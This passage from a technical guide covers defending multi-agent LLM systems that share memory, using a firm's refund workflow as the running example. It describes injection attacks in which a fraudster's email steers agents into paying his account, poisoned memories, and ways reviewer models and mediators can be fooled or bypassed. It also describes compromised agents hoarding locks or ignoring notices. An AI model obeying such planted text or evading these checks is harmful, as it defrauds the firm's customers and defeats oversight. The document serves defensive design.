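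The employee's approval must apply to the exact account number that the mediator commits. If Intake could edit the proposal after the phone call, the firm could pay a different account from the one the employee confirmed. The mediator therefore never edits a staged proposal, and any correction starts again at step one. It also logs refusals, because repeated rejections may be the only sign that someone is probing the system for weaknesses.

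### What each kind of check can catch

The seven steps combine several kinds of mediator, which fail on different requests.

| Kind of check | What it catches | What it misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Schema and policy code | Malformed requests, forbidden operations, payments over a limit | A valid account number that belongs to a fraudster |
| Labels that travel with data | A number that came from a stranger's email, even after several agents copied it | False data from a trusted source, and data with a wrong label |
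| A model as reviewer | Contradictions and notes that don't fit the rest of the record | Claims it can't verify, mistakes it shares with the worker, text written to fool it |
| A vote among agents | Slips by a minority | Mistakes that most of them share, for example from one bad record |
| A person | Fraud that a phone call would expose | Whatever a busy employee approves without looking |

*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (Banu, 2026) compares schema validators to chaperone proteins, which force other proteins to fold correctly. Like these proteins, a validator enforces only the right shape.

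Code that searches text for suspicious words is less dependable than code that checks fields. Wang (2026), in *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems*, planted false facts, preferences and instructions in agents' working state and tested whether the agents' answers adopted them. A keyword detector flagged answers that corrected the false fact, because "not Lyon, but Paris" contains the word "Lyon". On such questions, its false-positive rate was 83%, measured against a model acting as judge.

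Models review answers better when they don't see the conversation that produced them. When Wang asked models to check their own answers in the same conversation, the share of contaminated answers stayed at 75% for GPT-4o mini, fell from 100% to 55% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and rose from 70% to 80% for Claude Sonnet 4 (a difference of two runs out of 20). In a separate test on eight models, a fresh call to the same model reduced contamination by 20% to 79% (median 36.5%). External validation eliminated contamination in five of the eight.

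It's not clear how far a firm could reproduce that last result. Wang describes the outside validation in one place as a comparison with clean reference outputs, which few firms have, and in another as a check by a different model. In another of Wang's tests on GPT-4o mini, outside validation left 25% of the answers contaminated, compared with none here. The safer conclusion is that the firm should give a reviewer the proposed change and the evidence for it in a new session, preferably with a different model.

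### What a checker gains

Suppose ten agents each make one request per round and each gets 5% of them wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance of at least one error in a round is

$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 40\%$$

A checker that catches a share $d$ of the errors lets through $0.05(1-d)$ per request. With $d = 0.8$, that is 1%, and the share of rounds with an uncaught error drops to

$$1 - 0.99^{10} \approx 9.6\%$$

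The checker also refuses some good requests. If it refuses 5% of them, nearly 39% of rounds will contain at least one wrong refusal.

The 9.6% figure is based on the assumption that the checker is equally likely to catch any error. If the checker runs on the same model as the workers, it may accept some errors because it would have made them itself. Let $s$ be the share of the workers' errors that the checker accepts for this reason. If it catches 80% of the others, it catches $0.8(1-s)$ of all the workers' errors.

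| Share of errors in the blind spot | Errors caught | Rounds with an uncaught error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 80% | 9.6% |
| 25% | 60% | 18.3% |
| 50% | 40% | 26.3% |
| 100% | 0% | 40.1% |

A second checker doesn't solve this. With no blind spot, a second independent checker would reduce the 9.6% to about 2%. If both checkers have the same blind spot covering half of the errors, the second one only reduces the 26.3% to 23.2%. Banu's error bounds for double checks also account for correlation between the errors. A check that uses different information, such as a phone call or a company register, would help more.

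Wang found that a fresh call to the same model caught a median of 36.5% of planted contamination. If a real checker caught the same share of ordinary errors, about 28% of rounds would still contain an uncaught error. This is only a rough guide, because ordinary errors may be easier or harder to catch than planted contamination.

### CaMeL: plan first, read later

A model that reviews text has to read the text, and a fraudster may have written it. Google DeepMind's CaMeL, published in 2025, avoids this by letting one model decide what to do before another reads anything from outside. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works:

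1. A privileged model reads only the user's instruction and writes a plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the plan and makes all the tool calls.
3. When the plan needs a fact from untrusted text, a quarantined model with no tools reads the text and returns the fact in a fixed form, for example as an account number.
4. The interpreter tags every value with its sources and with who may read it. (CaMeL calls these tags capabilities, but they describe data and don't grant access.)
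5. Before each tool call, a policy function looks at the tool, its arguments and their tags, and then allows or denies the call.

An instruction hidden in an email can change the value that the quarantined model returns, but it can't add a step to the plan. The fraudster can still supply his own account number, which is why the fifth step is necessary. A policy that forbids payments to an account number taken from an email would stop him.

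This protection doesn't require recognising an attack, but the user's instruction must be trustworthy. That is reasonable to assume when one person uses one assistant. When agents share a store, the "user" of Payments may be the Planner, which may have written the task after reading a note planted by an attacker. The privileged model would then build its plan from the attacker's words. The firm should write the plan for refunds in advance and let tasks fill in only the customer and refund numbers.

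CaMeL also blocks legitimate work. Nikolaou and colleagues ran it with Claude Haiku 4.5, without any attacks, on the 97 ordinary tasks of AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates office, travel, banking and Slack software. CaMeL completed only 49 of them. In 22 others, the plan didn't do what the user wanted, and a stronger planning model would probably make fewer of these mistakes. CaMeL's policies blocked most of the rest. The researchers didn't run the same model without CaMeL, so the test doesn't show how many more tasks the model would have completed without the protection.

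Because CaMeL checks one call at a time, it can't easily enforce a rule about the whole job. The firm might require that every reported account change ends in a confirmation or a rejection. In the temporal logic that Nikolaou and colleagues use, this becomes

$$\mathbf{AG}(\text{reported} \Rightarrow \mathbf{AF}(\text{confirmed} \lor \text{rejected}))$$

$\mathbf{AG}$ means "at every point on every possible path through the plan", and $\mathbf{AF}$ means "eventually, on every path". Their extension, CaMeLoT, turns the plan into a finite set of states and searches for a path that breaks the rule. If it finds one, it returns that path to the privileged model, which revises the plan before any tool runs.

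CaMeLoT caught all seven unsafe plans in a test based on a security team's work, while a simplified CaMeL caught one. Nikolaou and colleagues had designed the rules to go beyond what CaMeL can express, so the score is weak evidence about ordinary attacks. CaMeLoT can't check facts that emerge only at run time, such as who can currently read a file, and it fully covered 22 of 28 CaMeL policies, so it supplements CaMeL's checks rather than replacing them.

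*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) criticises the use of Python for the plans. Even the restricted version keeps dynamic typing, exceptions and reflection (a program's ability to inspect and change itself), which make it hard to prove where information can flow. Nikolaou and colleagues did analyse the plans, but they first had to have the model rewrite some operations.

### Fides: hide only what would taint the planner

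Some jobs can't be planned in advance, because the next step depends on what an email contains. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, built Fides at Microsoft for such cases. Like CaMeL, it keeps untrusted data out of the planning model's context, an approach that *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) traces to Simon Willison's "dual LLM" pattern. But the planner in Fides chooses each step after seeing the results of the last one:

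1. Each tool result carries an integrity label, trusted or untrusted, and a list of permitted readers.
2. When the system combines data, the result is trusted only if every part was. Its readers are those permitted to read every part, so data open to Intake and the Planner, combined with data open to the Planner and Payments, is open only to the Planner.
3. If a result would lower the integrity of the planner's context, the system puts it in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The planner can pass the variable to a tool without reading it.
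4. If the planner needs to know something about the hidden text, an isolated model without tools can answer in a restricted form, such as yes or no.
5. The planner may also open the variable, but its context then takes on the variable's label.
6. Before each tool call, a program checks the labels. Important actions require a trusted context, and data may go only to its permitted readers.

This solves much of the problem with Biba's low-water-mark policy, under which one email dropped all four agents to the lowest level. An agent in Fides can move untrusted text around and keep its level, as long as it never opens the text.

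Costa and colleagues tested Fides on AgentDojo with GPT-4o and compared it with a basic planner that sees everything. The right-hand column shows the average completion rate across the four kinds of software.

| | Successful attacks | Tasks completed when nobody attacked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Basic planner, no policy checks | 152 | 84% |
| Basic planner with policy checks | 0 | 42% |
| Fides, no policy checks | 21 | 61% |
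| Fides with policy checks | 0 | 50% |

The policy checks stopped the attacks whether or not the planner hid anything. Hiding untrusted text let the planner do some of the work that the checks would otherwise have blocked, but full protection still reduced completed tasks from 84% to 50%. OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, handled the variables better and completed 16 percentage points more tasks with Fides than with the basic planner with checks. In banking, GPT-4o's completed tasks fell from 98.8% to 52.5%, partly because many of those tasks told the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policy can't distinguish from an attack.

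Two choices in the experiment make the count of zero successful attacks look better than a firm should expect. Costa and colleagues labelled a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, so no attack could arrive through a field they had wrongly trusted. A firm has to label its data without knowing where an attack will come from. AgentDojo's own scoring also counted three attacks against the fully protected Fides as successful, and the researchers reclassified them after reading the logs.

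Even with Fides, an email can get the isolated model to produce an empty or misleading summary, and someone who can see which tools the agent calls can infer something about the hidden data. In a shared store, the labels have to stay with each item after the session ends. If Intake saves an untrusted number in a note without its label, Payments will read it as ordinary data.

### Checks between agents

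Wang tested how well checks at each handover work in a chain of four GPT-4o mini agents with separate contexts. Wang planted contamination only in the first agent and ran the chain 100 times each with no validation, with validation at every handover, and with an adaptive anomaly detector at every handover instead.

Without validation, the first agent gave contaminated output in 40% of runs, the second in 47%, the third in 72% and the fourth in 75%. The fourth agent's role was "Validator", but that label didn't reduce contamination here. With validation at every boundary, at least one agent was still contaminated in 60% of runs, but none of the 100 final outputs was, whereas the anomaly detector let four contaminated outputs through.

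This is close to the best possible result, because the validator could compare each output with a clean version made before the contamination. Wang calls it an upper bound. The firm can make a similar comparison for refund amounts, which it can recompute from invoices, but not for free-form notes. Zero failures in 100 runs is compatible with a failure rate of about 3%, and the runs covered only five scenarios.

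Agents with long-term memory pass information on in more ways than a chain does. *MAPLE-Guard* (Xiong, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) puts gates at four points: when an agent writes a memory, when an agent retrieves one, when a private memory becomes shared, and when another agent reuses it. A fixed formula adds up eight warning signs, such as an outside source, a claim that the memory has been verified, or wording that tells the reader which answer to choose. Where the memory came from and how it travelled make up 44% of the weight. The gates block writing and retrieval at a score of about 0.5 but block sharing at only 0.34, so the test for sharing is stricter.

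In one experiment, Xiong and colleagues used a Gemma model to compare all four gates with the retrieval gate alone. Teams of agents chose actions in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps, while attackers poisoned the agents' memories.

| | Tasks the team got right | Honest agents' answers that used a poisoned memory and failed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All four gates | 88.4% | 0.1% |
| Retrieval gate only | 65.0% | 21.6% |
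| All four gates, without feedback on correct answers | 67.7% | 16.3% |

The first two rows suggest that filtering memories only when agents retrieve them is too late, but the third row seriously qualifies that conclusion. MAPLE-Guard normally receives feedback after each task on whether the answer was right, and lowers its trust in the memories that contributed to a wrong one. Xiong and colleagues took this feedback from the benchmark's answer key. Without it, the four gates did little better than the retrieval gate did with it. The firm could use confirmed refunds as feedback, but it would get them late and only for some of its work.

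In a second benchmark, which tests memory over long conversations, removing the gate on sharing did more harm than removing any other gate, reducing the share of correct tasks from 73.6% to 60.0%. When nobody attacked, the gates did little harm, with results ranging from 1.5 points lower to 7 points higher. On one set of tool attacks, PIGuard, a filter trained to recognise injections, did better than MAPLE-Guard, keeping 60.5% of tasks correct compared with 33.3%. All four gates also rely on accurate records of who wrote each memory, so an attacker who can forge those records may get past them.

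### When the mediator is the weak point

A mediator that can write to every field has the combined authority of all the agents. If somebody takes it over or misleads it, it becomes a confused deputy with more power than Hardy's compiler had. The firm can reduce this risk by splitting the mediator. The part that reads and judges requests cannot write. A separate short program commits changes, and it accepts only staged proposals that have the required approval. This program is still powerful, but it reads no prose and is small enough to test thoroughly.

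Planted text can also reach a model that reviews requests. A yes-or-no answer limits the damage in Fides, where Costa and colleagues reason that a single bit is unlikely to carry an attack. But if "yes" releases a payment, a fraudster only has to get the reviewer to answer "yes". The reviewer should therefore be able to block requests that the rules allow, but not approve requests that they forbid. The firm can also show the reviewer the parsed fields instead of the email, and treat any answer other than a plain "yes" as a refusal.

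Mediators create queues, especially if a person does the checking. Suppose an employee can confirm 12 account changes an hour and requests arrive at random at an average rate of $\lambda$ per hour. In the simplest queueing model, the average time until a request is finished is

$$\frac{1}{12 - \lambda} \text{ hours}$$

The delay is 30 minutes at 10 requests an hour, an hour at 11, and two hours at 11.5. Because a small increase in work can make delays much longer, code should handle as many requests as it can before they reach the employee. MAPLE-Guard's gates, for example, need no extra model calls. The firm also has to decide what happens when the mediator is down. Research can keep writing notes, but payments should stop, and a staged change should expire if nobody confirms it.

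Long queues also make the check less reliable. Costa and colleagues warn of confirmation fatigue, in which people approve prompts without reading them. The employee needs to receive few requests, see the exact change each would make, and have a reason to read them. The firm can occasionally mix in a fake request that he ought to refuse. If he approves several of these, the firm knows it can't rely on his approvals.

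Delays tempt developers to bypass the mediator, perhaps with a script that has its own database password for urgent corrections. People keep using the script after the emergency because it is convenient, and sooner or later an agent finds the password. To prevent this, the store should accept writes only from the program that commits changes. The firm can keep an emergency route, but it should require two people, expire within hours and use the same log. Every night, the firm can check the store's own list of changes for any that are missing from the mediator's log, which would mean they were made another way.

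### Who decides what becomes shared

The checks so far ask whether an agent may write an item and whether the item looks sound. A note can pass both and still not belong in the shared store, because it is trivial, temporary or useful to only one agent. Cuadros, Maiga and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Collaborative Memory as Artificial Selection in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, argue that somebody should make this choice openly. They distinguish four ways of making it:

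- Everything that agents save stays. This takes no effort, but plausible errors stay too.
- People write principles and a program or model enforces them. This handles large volumes but misses whatever the principles omit.
- A test or metric decides. This works for measurable qualities, and agents may learn to satisfy the metric without doing what it was meant to encourage.
- A person approves each item. This allows for judgment, but one person can become a bottleneck and may impose his own biases.

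The best of these methods depends on what the store is for, so Cuadros and colleagues don't rank them. They also propose keeping four kinds of memory apart: each agent's private notes, shared lessons and decisions, an archive, and the working state of current projects. Only the shared lessons need full approval. Too much sharing spreads one agent's mistakes to all the others and makes specialised agents more alike, but with too little, each agent repeats errors the others have already made.

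Their evidence comes from one running system and has no comparison group. Before the system had rules for approval, three false entries stayed in an automatic memory file until an audit found them. An agent also fabricated something after the rules were added, and the operator responded with a new rule on when agents should abstain. At the time of writing, the system held 12 event records and eight principles. One person can easily read that much, but nobody could approve a thousand notes a day that way.

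The firm should therefore reserve human approval for notes that tell other agents how to behave. In Wang's tests, Llama 3.1 8B rejected a false fact that contradicted its existing knowledge, but still followed planted preferences and instructions ten turns later. Other models accepted false facts, so facts need checking too, but a program can often do this by comparing them with a register or an invoice. It has no such record for checking a note that says "customers of this type don't need a phone call", so a manager should have to approve that note before Intake, the Planner or Payments can read it.

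## Coordinating agents that write at the same time

A mediator can approve two correct changes and still lose one of them. Suppose a customer tells one agent that she has moved, while Research finds out that her company has a new owner. Both agents read her record, and each later sends back the whole record with only its own change, so the second write erases the first agent's change.

| Time | Event | Address in the store | Owner in the store |
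| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 09:00:00 | Intake reads the record | Mill Lane 3 | Weber |
| 09:00:02 | Research reads the record | Mill Lane 3 | Weber |
| 09:00:20 | Intake saves its copy with the new address | Harbour Street 8 | Weber |
| 09:00:35 | Research saves its copy with the new owner | Mill Lane 3 | Nowak |

The research agent has put the old address back without knowing that it had changed, which database engineers call a lost update. Both agents had permission, got their own fact right, and received a message that the save had worked.

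The firm can prevent this loss by having agents send only the fields they changed. That doesn't help when two agents change the same field or both add a line to the same note.

Ordinary database programs run the same risk, but only for a few milliseconds. An agent works from its copy for as long as the model takes to generate an answer. If other agents write to a record at random at an average rate $\lambda$, the chance that at least one of them does so within time $t$ is

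$$1 - e^{-\lambda t}$$

With one write a minute, this is 0.008% for a program that takes five milliseconds and 39% for an agent that takes 30 seconds.

### Lost updates in existing systems

*Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (Khan, 2026) reproduced the problem in two existing systems. On a server running Letta, a memory system for agents, four agents added their next step to one shared plan at the same time. Over six rounds, 18 of the 24 additions disappeared. In deer-flow, an agent application from ByteDance, a later step overwrote a to-do list with an empty value, so the list was gone at the end of the run. *S-Bus* (2026), an earlier paper by Khan, reports silent overwrites in all 20 trials in which four agents wrote to one entry.

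These tests deliberately made agents collide, so they don't show how often collisions happen in practice. Khan also searched 600 records of agent teams at work for cases where an agent acted on data that another agent had since changed, and found none. Few of those teams read and wrote shared data in a way that would allow this. When three agents shared a workspace, agents acted on outdated data in 89 of 100 sessions.

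Outdated data does more harm in some tasks than in others. Khan reran agents that had read an item before another agent filled it in, this time giving them the missing text. An agent reviewing a document changed its verdict in all 43 cases, while an agent writing a definition changed its decision in none of 100, because its work hardly depended on what it had read.

### Locks and leases

A lock lets one agent at a time work on a record:

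1. The agent asks the store for the lock and waits if another agent has it.
2. It reads the record, does its work and saves the result.
3. It releases the lock.

In the example, Research would have waited until 09:00:20 and then read the new address. The store has to refuse writes from any agent without the lock, because a note on the task board saying that Intake is editing the record won't stop an agent that overlooks it.

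An agent that stalls while holding a lock blocks every other agent that needs the record. Two agents can also block each other. If Intake holds the customer record and waits for the list of refunds, while the Planner holds the list and waits for the record, neither can continue. Programmers call this a deadlock and avoid it by making programs take locks in a fixed order, but an agent often doesn't know at the start which records it will need. A compromised agent can also take locks on purpose and keep them.

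A lease is a lock that expires. This frees the record, but the stalled agent may recover later and finish its write. The store can prevent that by giving each lease a higher number than the last, called a fencing number:

1. At 09:00:00, the store leases the record to Research for 60 seconds under number 33.
2. Research's model stops responding, and the lease runs out.
3. The store leases the record to Intake under number 34, and Intake saves the new address.
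4. At 09:01:30, Research recovers and sends its old copy under number 33. The store refuses it.

The store should accept a write only if it carries the latest number the store has issued. If the store checked only against the numbers on earlier writes, Research could save its copy after Intake had read the record but before Intake had saved anything.

A short lease cuts off honest but slow agents, and a long one makes the others wait. Agents can renew their leases, but an agent stuck in a loop may renew forever, so the firm should limit the number of renewals. Fencing numbers protect only the systems that check them. The payment program has to check the number before it sends money, because refusing a late write to the store won't bring the money back.

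### Version checks

With version checks, agents work in parallel, and the store looks for a conflict only when one of them saves:

1. Intake and Research both read version 7 of the record.
2. Intake saves its change on condition that the record is still at version 7. The store accepts it and calls the result version 8.
3. Research sends its change on the same condition, and the store refuses it.
4. Research reads version 8, redoes its work and tries again.

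The store has to compare the version and save the change as a single step, so that nobody can write in between.

After a refusal, a careless agent can defeat the check by resending its old copy with the record's new version number, 8. The software around the model should therefore handle the version numbers. It attaches the number of the version the model saw, and after a refusal it shows the model the new record before allowing another attempt. The model may still repeat its old answer, so the mediator can hold any write that restores a value another agent has just replaced.

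Slow agents may never complete a write. If other agents write once a minute on average, an agent that needs 30 seconds succeeds on 61% of its attempts. One that needs five minutes succeeds on $e^{-5}$, or 0.7%, and needs about 148 attempts on average. After a few refusals, the store should give a slow agent a lease. A compromised agent could block other agents' writes by making trivial changes every few seconds, which is a reason to limit how often each agent may write.

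The check also has to cover agents that read without saving anything. In one of Khan's tests, the store checked only agents that saved a change. In 3 of 100 sessions, an agent read an outdated support ticket and passed its conclusion to a colleague without saving anything, so the store never checked the agent.

### What waiting and redoing cost

Khan measured the overhead of version checks and locks on three small workloads. Version checks added about 8% to token use on one workload and no clearly measurable amount on the others. Locks added substantial overhead mainly on the workload with three agents in sequence, where the increase was 62% with GPT-4o and 124% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. In a separate test with more collisions, each refused write led to about one extra generation.

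Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) got much worse results for both methods in *CoAgent*. They designed ten pairs of tasks to collide and ran each pair ten times under each method.

| Method | Speed compared with running one agent after the other | Main problem |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No coordination | About 1.5 times | Only 13% of trials ended correctly |
| Locks held until the task ends | 1.04 times | 0.81 deadlocks per trial |
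| Version checks with a full restart | 0.93 times | 0.95 restarts per trial and 83% more tokens |
| CoAgent | 1.4 times | An agent misjudged a notice in 5 of 100 trials |

The difference probably comes mostly from how often the agents collided. Lyu and colleagues' agents also read widely at the start of a task, so they held many locks and had many versions that could go out of date. Khan's figures may also be low partly because some of the work wasn't done. On one workload, both methods dropped the second agent's change in every session, which saved tokens.

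Lyu and colleagues built CoAgent to avoid full restarts. It ranks the agents before they start. If a higher-ranked agent changes something that a lower-ranked one has already read, CoAgent notifies the lower-ranked agent, which decides whether the change matters and redoes only the affected steps. CoAgent itself reverses and reapplies writes made in the wrong order. Irreversible actions, such as payments, wait until all higher-ranked agents have finished.

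This relies on the agent to judge the notice correctly. A faulty agent may dismiss an important change, and a compromised one can ignore every notice. For refunds, the payment program should recheck that the account and amount are current, whatever Payments concludes.

### One writer per item

The firm can also give each item a single writer. Other agents send their changes to that writer, which handles them one at a time. The program that commits the changes the mediator has approved could be that writer, because the firm's store already accepts changes only from that program.

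A single writer can still lose an update if it saves Intake's copy of the record and then overwrites it with Research's. It should instead accept specific changes, such as "set the address to Harbour Street 8", and check which version of the record each change started from. If the writer stops, all changes wait, and an attacker who takes it over controls every item it owns.

Agents can also go wrong when each writes only its own items. Lyu and colleagues recorded an example on a live cluster of computers. A repair agent had to replace a faulty version of the software on several services, while a release agent had to make a test copy of one of them. The repair agent listed the services before the test copy existed. The release agent read the faulty version after 4.5 seconds and used it to create the copy at 6.1 seconds. At 8.2 seconds, the repair agent fixed the original services but not the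 copy.

Both agents reported success, but the test copy still had the faulty version. If either had finished before the other began, the result would have been correct. Dividing up the writes didn't help because the release agent's mistake came from what it had read.

### Vats: one boundary for access and timing

Mark Miller's 2006 thesis *Robust Composition* describes a way to handle access control and concurrency together. Miller groups a program's objects, which are small units that hold data and respond to requests, into vats. Objects in the same vat can call each other directly and share state, while objects in different vats can only send each other messages.

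A vat works as follows:

1. Incoming messages join a queue.
2. The vat takes one message and finishes all the work it triggers before it takes the next. During that time, objects in the vat can change shared data without interference.
3. If an object needs something from another vat, it sends a message and carries on. It receives a placeholder for the answer, called a promise.

No other agent can change the data halfway through a step, so the objects don't need locks. The usual kind of deadlock can't occur either, because no vat stops to wait for another. An object can send messages only to objects for which it has a capability, so the boundary that prevents interference also limits access.

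The main weakness is that an object that loops forever stops its whole vat, so objects in the same vat need to be reliable enough to share that risk. Other vats keep running, although they may never get an answer from the stopped vat.

This suggests that the firm should put the customer records in one vat with the short programs that change them, and keep all four agents outside. A language model inside the vat would stop all other work for 30 seconds each time it generated an answer. But an agent outside the vat reads a record in one step and writes to it in a later one. The record may change in between, so the agent's message still has to include a version number.

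### Blackboards and their schedulers

Blackboard systems were an early form of a shared store with a coordinator. The best-known example is Hearsay-II, a speech recognition system developed at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1970s. Separate programs specialised in sounds, words or phrases and posted their guesses on a common blackboard. When a new guess appeared, every program that could build on it requested to run. A scheduler estimated which request would help most, ran that program and checked the blackboard again.

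Running one program at a time prevents lost updates, but the scheduler chooses the most promising contribution without checking that it's correct. If programs rate their own usefulness, one that overrates its usefulness will run too often, so a firm that copies this design should base priorities on each program's measured reliability.

*Tracking State Footprints* (2026) proposes a similar role for orchestrators of LLM agents. Each task declares which data it will read and write, or the orchestrator infers this, and the orchestrator checks for conflicts before others can see the results. Tasks that share no data can run at the same time. How finely to track the data is an open question. If the unit is a file, two agents working on unrelated functions in the same file would appear to conflict. Agents may declare too little, by mistake or on purpose, so the store should refuse access to anything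 a task hasn't declared.

### Logs and data that merge

An append-only log prevents agents from overwriting each other's changes because they can only add entries. The store numbers the entries in order, and a program works out the current state from the whole list. If Intake added "customer reports new address" and Research added "company has new owner", the log would keep both.

A faulty agent that doesn't receive a confirmation may add its entry again. If each entry has a unique identifier, the store can ignore the repeat. A compromised agent can't erase anything, but it can add false entries or flood the log. The program that works out the current state needs a rule for conflicting entries. If it uses the latest entry, Research can still restore the old address by adding it again.

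Mergeable data types go further and let each agent change its own copy. Computer scientists call them conflict-free replicated data types, or CRDTs. Their merge operation, written $\sqcup$, has to satisfy three conditions:

$$a \sqcup b = b \sqcup a, \qquad (a \sqcup b) \sqcup c = a \sqcup (b \sqcup c), \qquad a \sqcup a = a$$

The order of merging then makes no difference, and merging the same copy twice does no harm. A set of tags works this way if agents only add to it, because the store can combine all the tags. A counter does too if each agent keeps its own tally. If Intake has counted three phone calls and Research two, the total is five, however often they exchange tallies.

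The conditions guarantee that all copies end up the same, but not that they are correct. A false tag spreads to every copy, and one agent can inflate the total. Mergeable types also can't enforce a shared spending limit, because two copies of Payments can each stay under the limit but together exceed it before they merge. Lyu and colleagues likewise object that most business rules don't fit these types.

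In deer-flow, a merge rule stopped the list from vanishing, and both test items remained after the empty write. But the fix then conflicted with another component that had defined the same list differently. All the software that uses an item has to merge it the same way.

### When two facts contradict each other

Free-form facts are hard to merge because they can contradict each other, as when a customer has two different current addresses on record. The memory service that Margalit and colleagues tested for access control also tries to resolve contradictions by marking the older fact as outdated. They wrote 200 pairs of conflicting statements, for example about the region in which a service runs. The two statements arrived one after the other in half of the pairs and at the same time in the rest.

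The service rejected 206 of the 400 writes before it could compare them. It admitted both statements in 90 pairs, and the newer one replaced the older each time, within about six seconds. With a sample of 90 pairs, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 4%.

The rejections came from a filter against duplicates, which runs before the check for contradictions. "The service runs in region A" and "the service runs in region B" have almost the same wording, so a filter that compares wording can reject the second as a duplicate of the first. The firm could lose a correction this way, and an agent whose correction is rejected as a duplicate may conclude that the store already has it.

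The test probably exaggerates the problem. The filter rejected the first statement of a pair about as often as the second, and most of the rejected texts were exact duplicates. This suggests many rejections came from repetitive test sentences rather than from the contradictions. Margalit and colleagues acknowledge both causes but don't separate them. They suggest checking for contradictions first when a fact comes in a structured form.

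Even without the filter, replacing older facts with newer ones is risky if outsiders can write. If a fraudster sends his account number after the real customer has confirmed hers, his number would replace hers. The firm should let a newer fact replace an older one only if the newer fact's source has at least the same integrity level as the older one's.

### Khan's levels of consistency

In March 2026, Yu and colleagues wrote that nobody had formally defined consistency for memory shared by several agents. Khan's paper, published in June, proposes a definition that treats each operation as a read, a period in which the model generates its answer, and a write. It lists what can go wrong and defines levels of consistency based on which of these failures a system prevents.

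| Level | Failure that this level adds to those already ruled out | Example in the firm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| L0 | None | Any of the failures below can happen |
| L1 | An agent saves work based on data that has changed since it read it | Research restores the old address |
| L2 | Work remains after the system has withdrawn something it relied on | Research's finding about an owner is withdrawn, but the Planner's task stays |
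| L3 | Actions take effect in a different order from the one the agent gave | A letter goes out before the address changes |
| L4 | An agent calls a tool that disappeared while it was working | Payments calls a bank connection that the firm has just removed |

The failure at L1 has an exact definition. Agent $i$ reads an item at time $r_i$ and saves its work at time $w_i$. Another agent $j$ writes a different value to the item at time $w_j$, such that

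$$r_i < w_j < w_i$$

In the example, Research read the record at 09:00:02, Intake wrote to it at 09:00:20, and Research saved at 09:00:35.

Khan used software to check proofs that each level can work as defined, and ran the protections for L1 and L2 with live models. For L3, Khan tested LangGraph, a widely used framework that starts all the tool calls in a model's turn at once. With GPT-4o mini, the actions took effect in the wrong order in 22 of 30 turns, although the transcript listed them correctly. The delays were simulated, so this rate is weak evidence of how often the problem occurs in real systems. Claude Haiku 4.5 made one call at a time and never had the problem. Running the calls one after another fixed the problem for the other models.

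Khan acknowledges that the order of the levels is partly a matter of taste. There are 24 ways to order the four failures, and a firm whose tools change often might want protection against missing tools first. The levels also assume that no agent is hostile, so a store at L4 can still hold a fraudster's account number if the number arrived in the right order.

### Hundreds of coding agents on one project

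Software companies have tried many of these methods on code. Cursor's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, a January 2026 post by Wilson Lin, describes running hundreds of agents at once on a single project. They wrote over a million lines of code. At first the agents had equal roles and coordinated through shared files.

According to *Scale Agents with Planners and Workers for Week-Long Coding*, an outside summary of the post, locks slowed 20 agents to the output of two or three. Agents held locks too long, forgot to release them or failed while holding them. If waiting for a single lock were the only cause, each agent would have needed it for a third to a half of its working time. Version checks were less fragile, but the agents still avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe edits because no agent was responsible for the whole project.

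Cursor then gave its agents separate roles. According to a blog post by Willison (2026), planners and sub-planners created tasks, workers carried them out, and a judge decided at the end of each cycle whether the project was complete. This is one company's experience with its own product, not a controlled comparison, but it suggests that version checks can prevent overwriting without getting agents to divide the work sensibly.

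Coding agents can also work in separate copies of the project and merge them later, which isn't possible with a live bank account. Lyu and colleagues point out that the usual merge tools detect only conflicting lines of text, so two changes can merge cleanly and still leave a program that doesn't run. The firm should test the merged version, even if each agent has tested its own copy.

### Matching the mechanism to the data

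For each kind of data, the firm can start with the mechanism in the table's second column and add protection if a writer is less reliable or more exposed to outsiders.

| Data | Reliable writers | Writers that often err or stall | Writers that outsiders can steer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Addresses and other single facts | Version check on each field | Version check with a forced reread and a limit on retries | Proposals only, which one program commits after a check |
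| Free-form notes | Append-only log | Append-only log with authors and entry identifiers | Separate log that other agents can't read before approval |
| Tasks that agents claim | Lease with a fencing number | Short lease with few renewals | No right to claim, so the mediator assigns tasks |
| Tags and counts | Mergeable data type | Mergeable data type with a limit per agent | Separate tally that triggers no action |
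| Payments and spending limits | One writer with a shared counter | One writer that also recomputes every amount | No direct writes, and one-time capabilities for approved refunds |
| Program code | Separate copies, with tests after merging | Small tasks from a planner, with tests after merging | Separate copy that a person reviews before merging |

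## Cutting off a failed agent and repairing the shared store

Version checks and leases keep agents from overwriting each other, but they don't stop an agent from saving false data in the right order. Suppose a hostile email takes over one session of Intake, and nobody notices for two days. In that time the session writes 40 items, of which 25 are entries in the list of reported changes and 15 are postal addresses and company owners that passed the mediator because they looked normal. Research uses 12 of those 15 in five notes, and the Planner acts on two of the notes.

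Some of the 40 items are probably genuine, because honest customers wrote to the firm on those days too. The firm has to find the false items and everything that came from them without throwing away two days of good work.

### What has to be in place beforehand

Most of the repair depends on decisions the firm made before the attack:

- The store has separate partitions for customers' claims, research notes, tasks and payments, so the firm can freeze one while agents keep working in the others. *AgentKernel* (2026), a design for an operating system for agents, keeps each agent's memory private by default, and other agents see an item only after someone has explicitly shared it.
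- Each session has a limit on how many items it may write and how long they may be. At 30 items a day, the compromised session could have written at most 60. Without a length limit, it could have put hundreds of false statements into one note.
- Every item carries a record of the session that wrote it and of what that session had read.
- The firm takes regular snapshots of the store and keeps them where no agent can write.
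- Each session has its own credentials, which the firm can revoke without stopping the rest.

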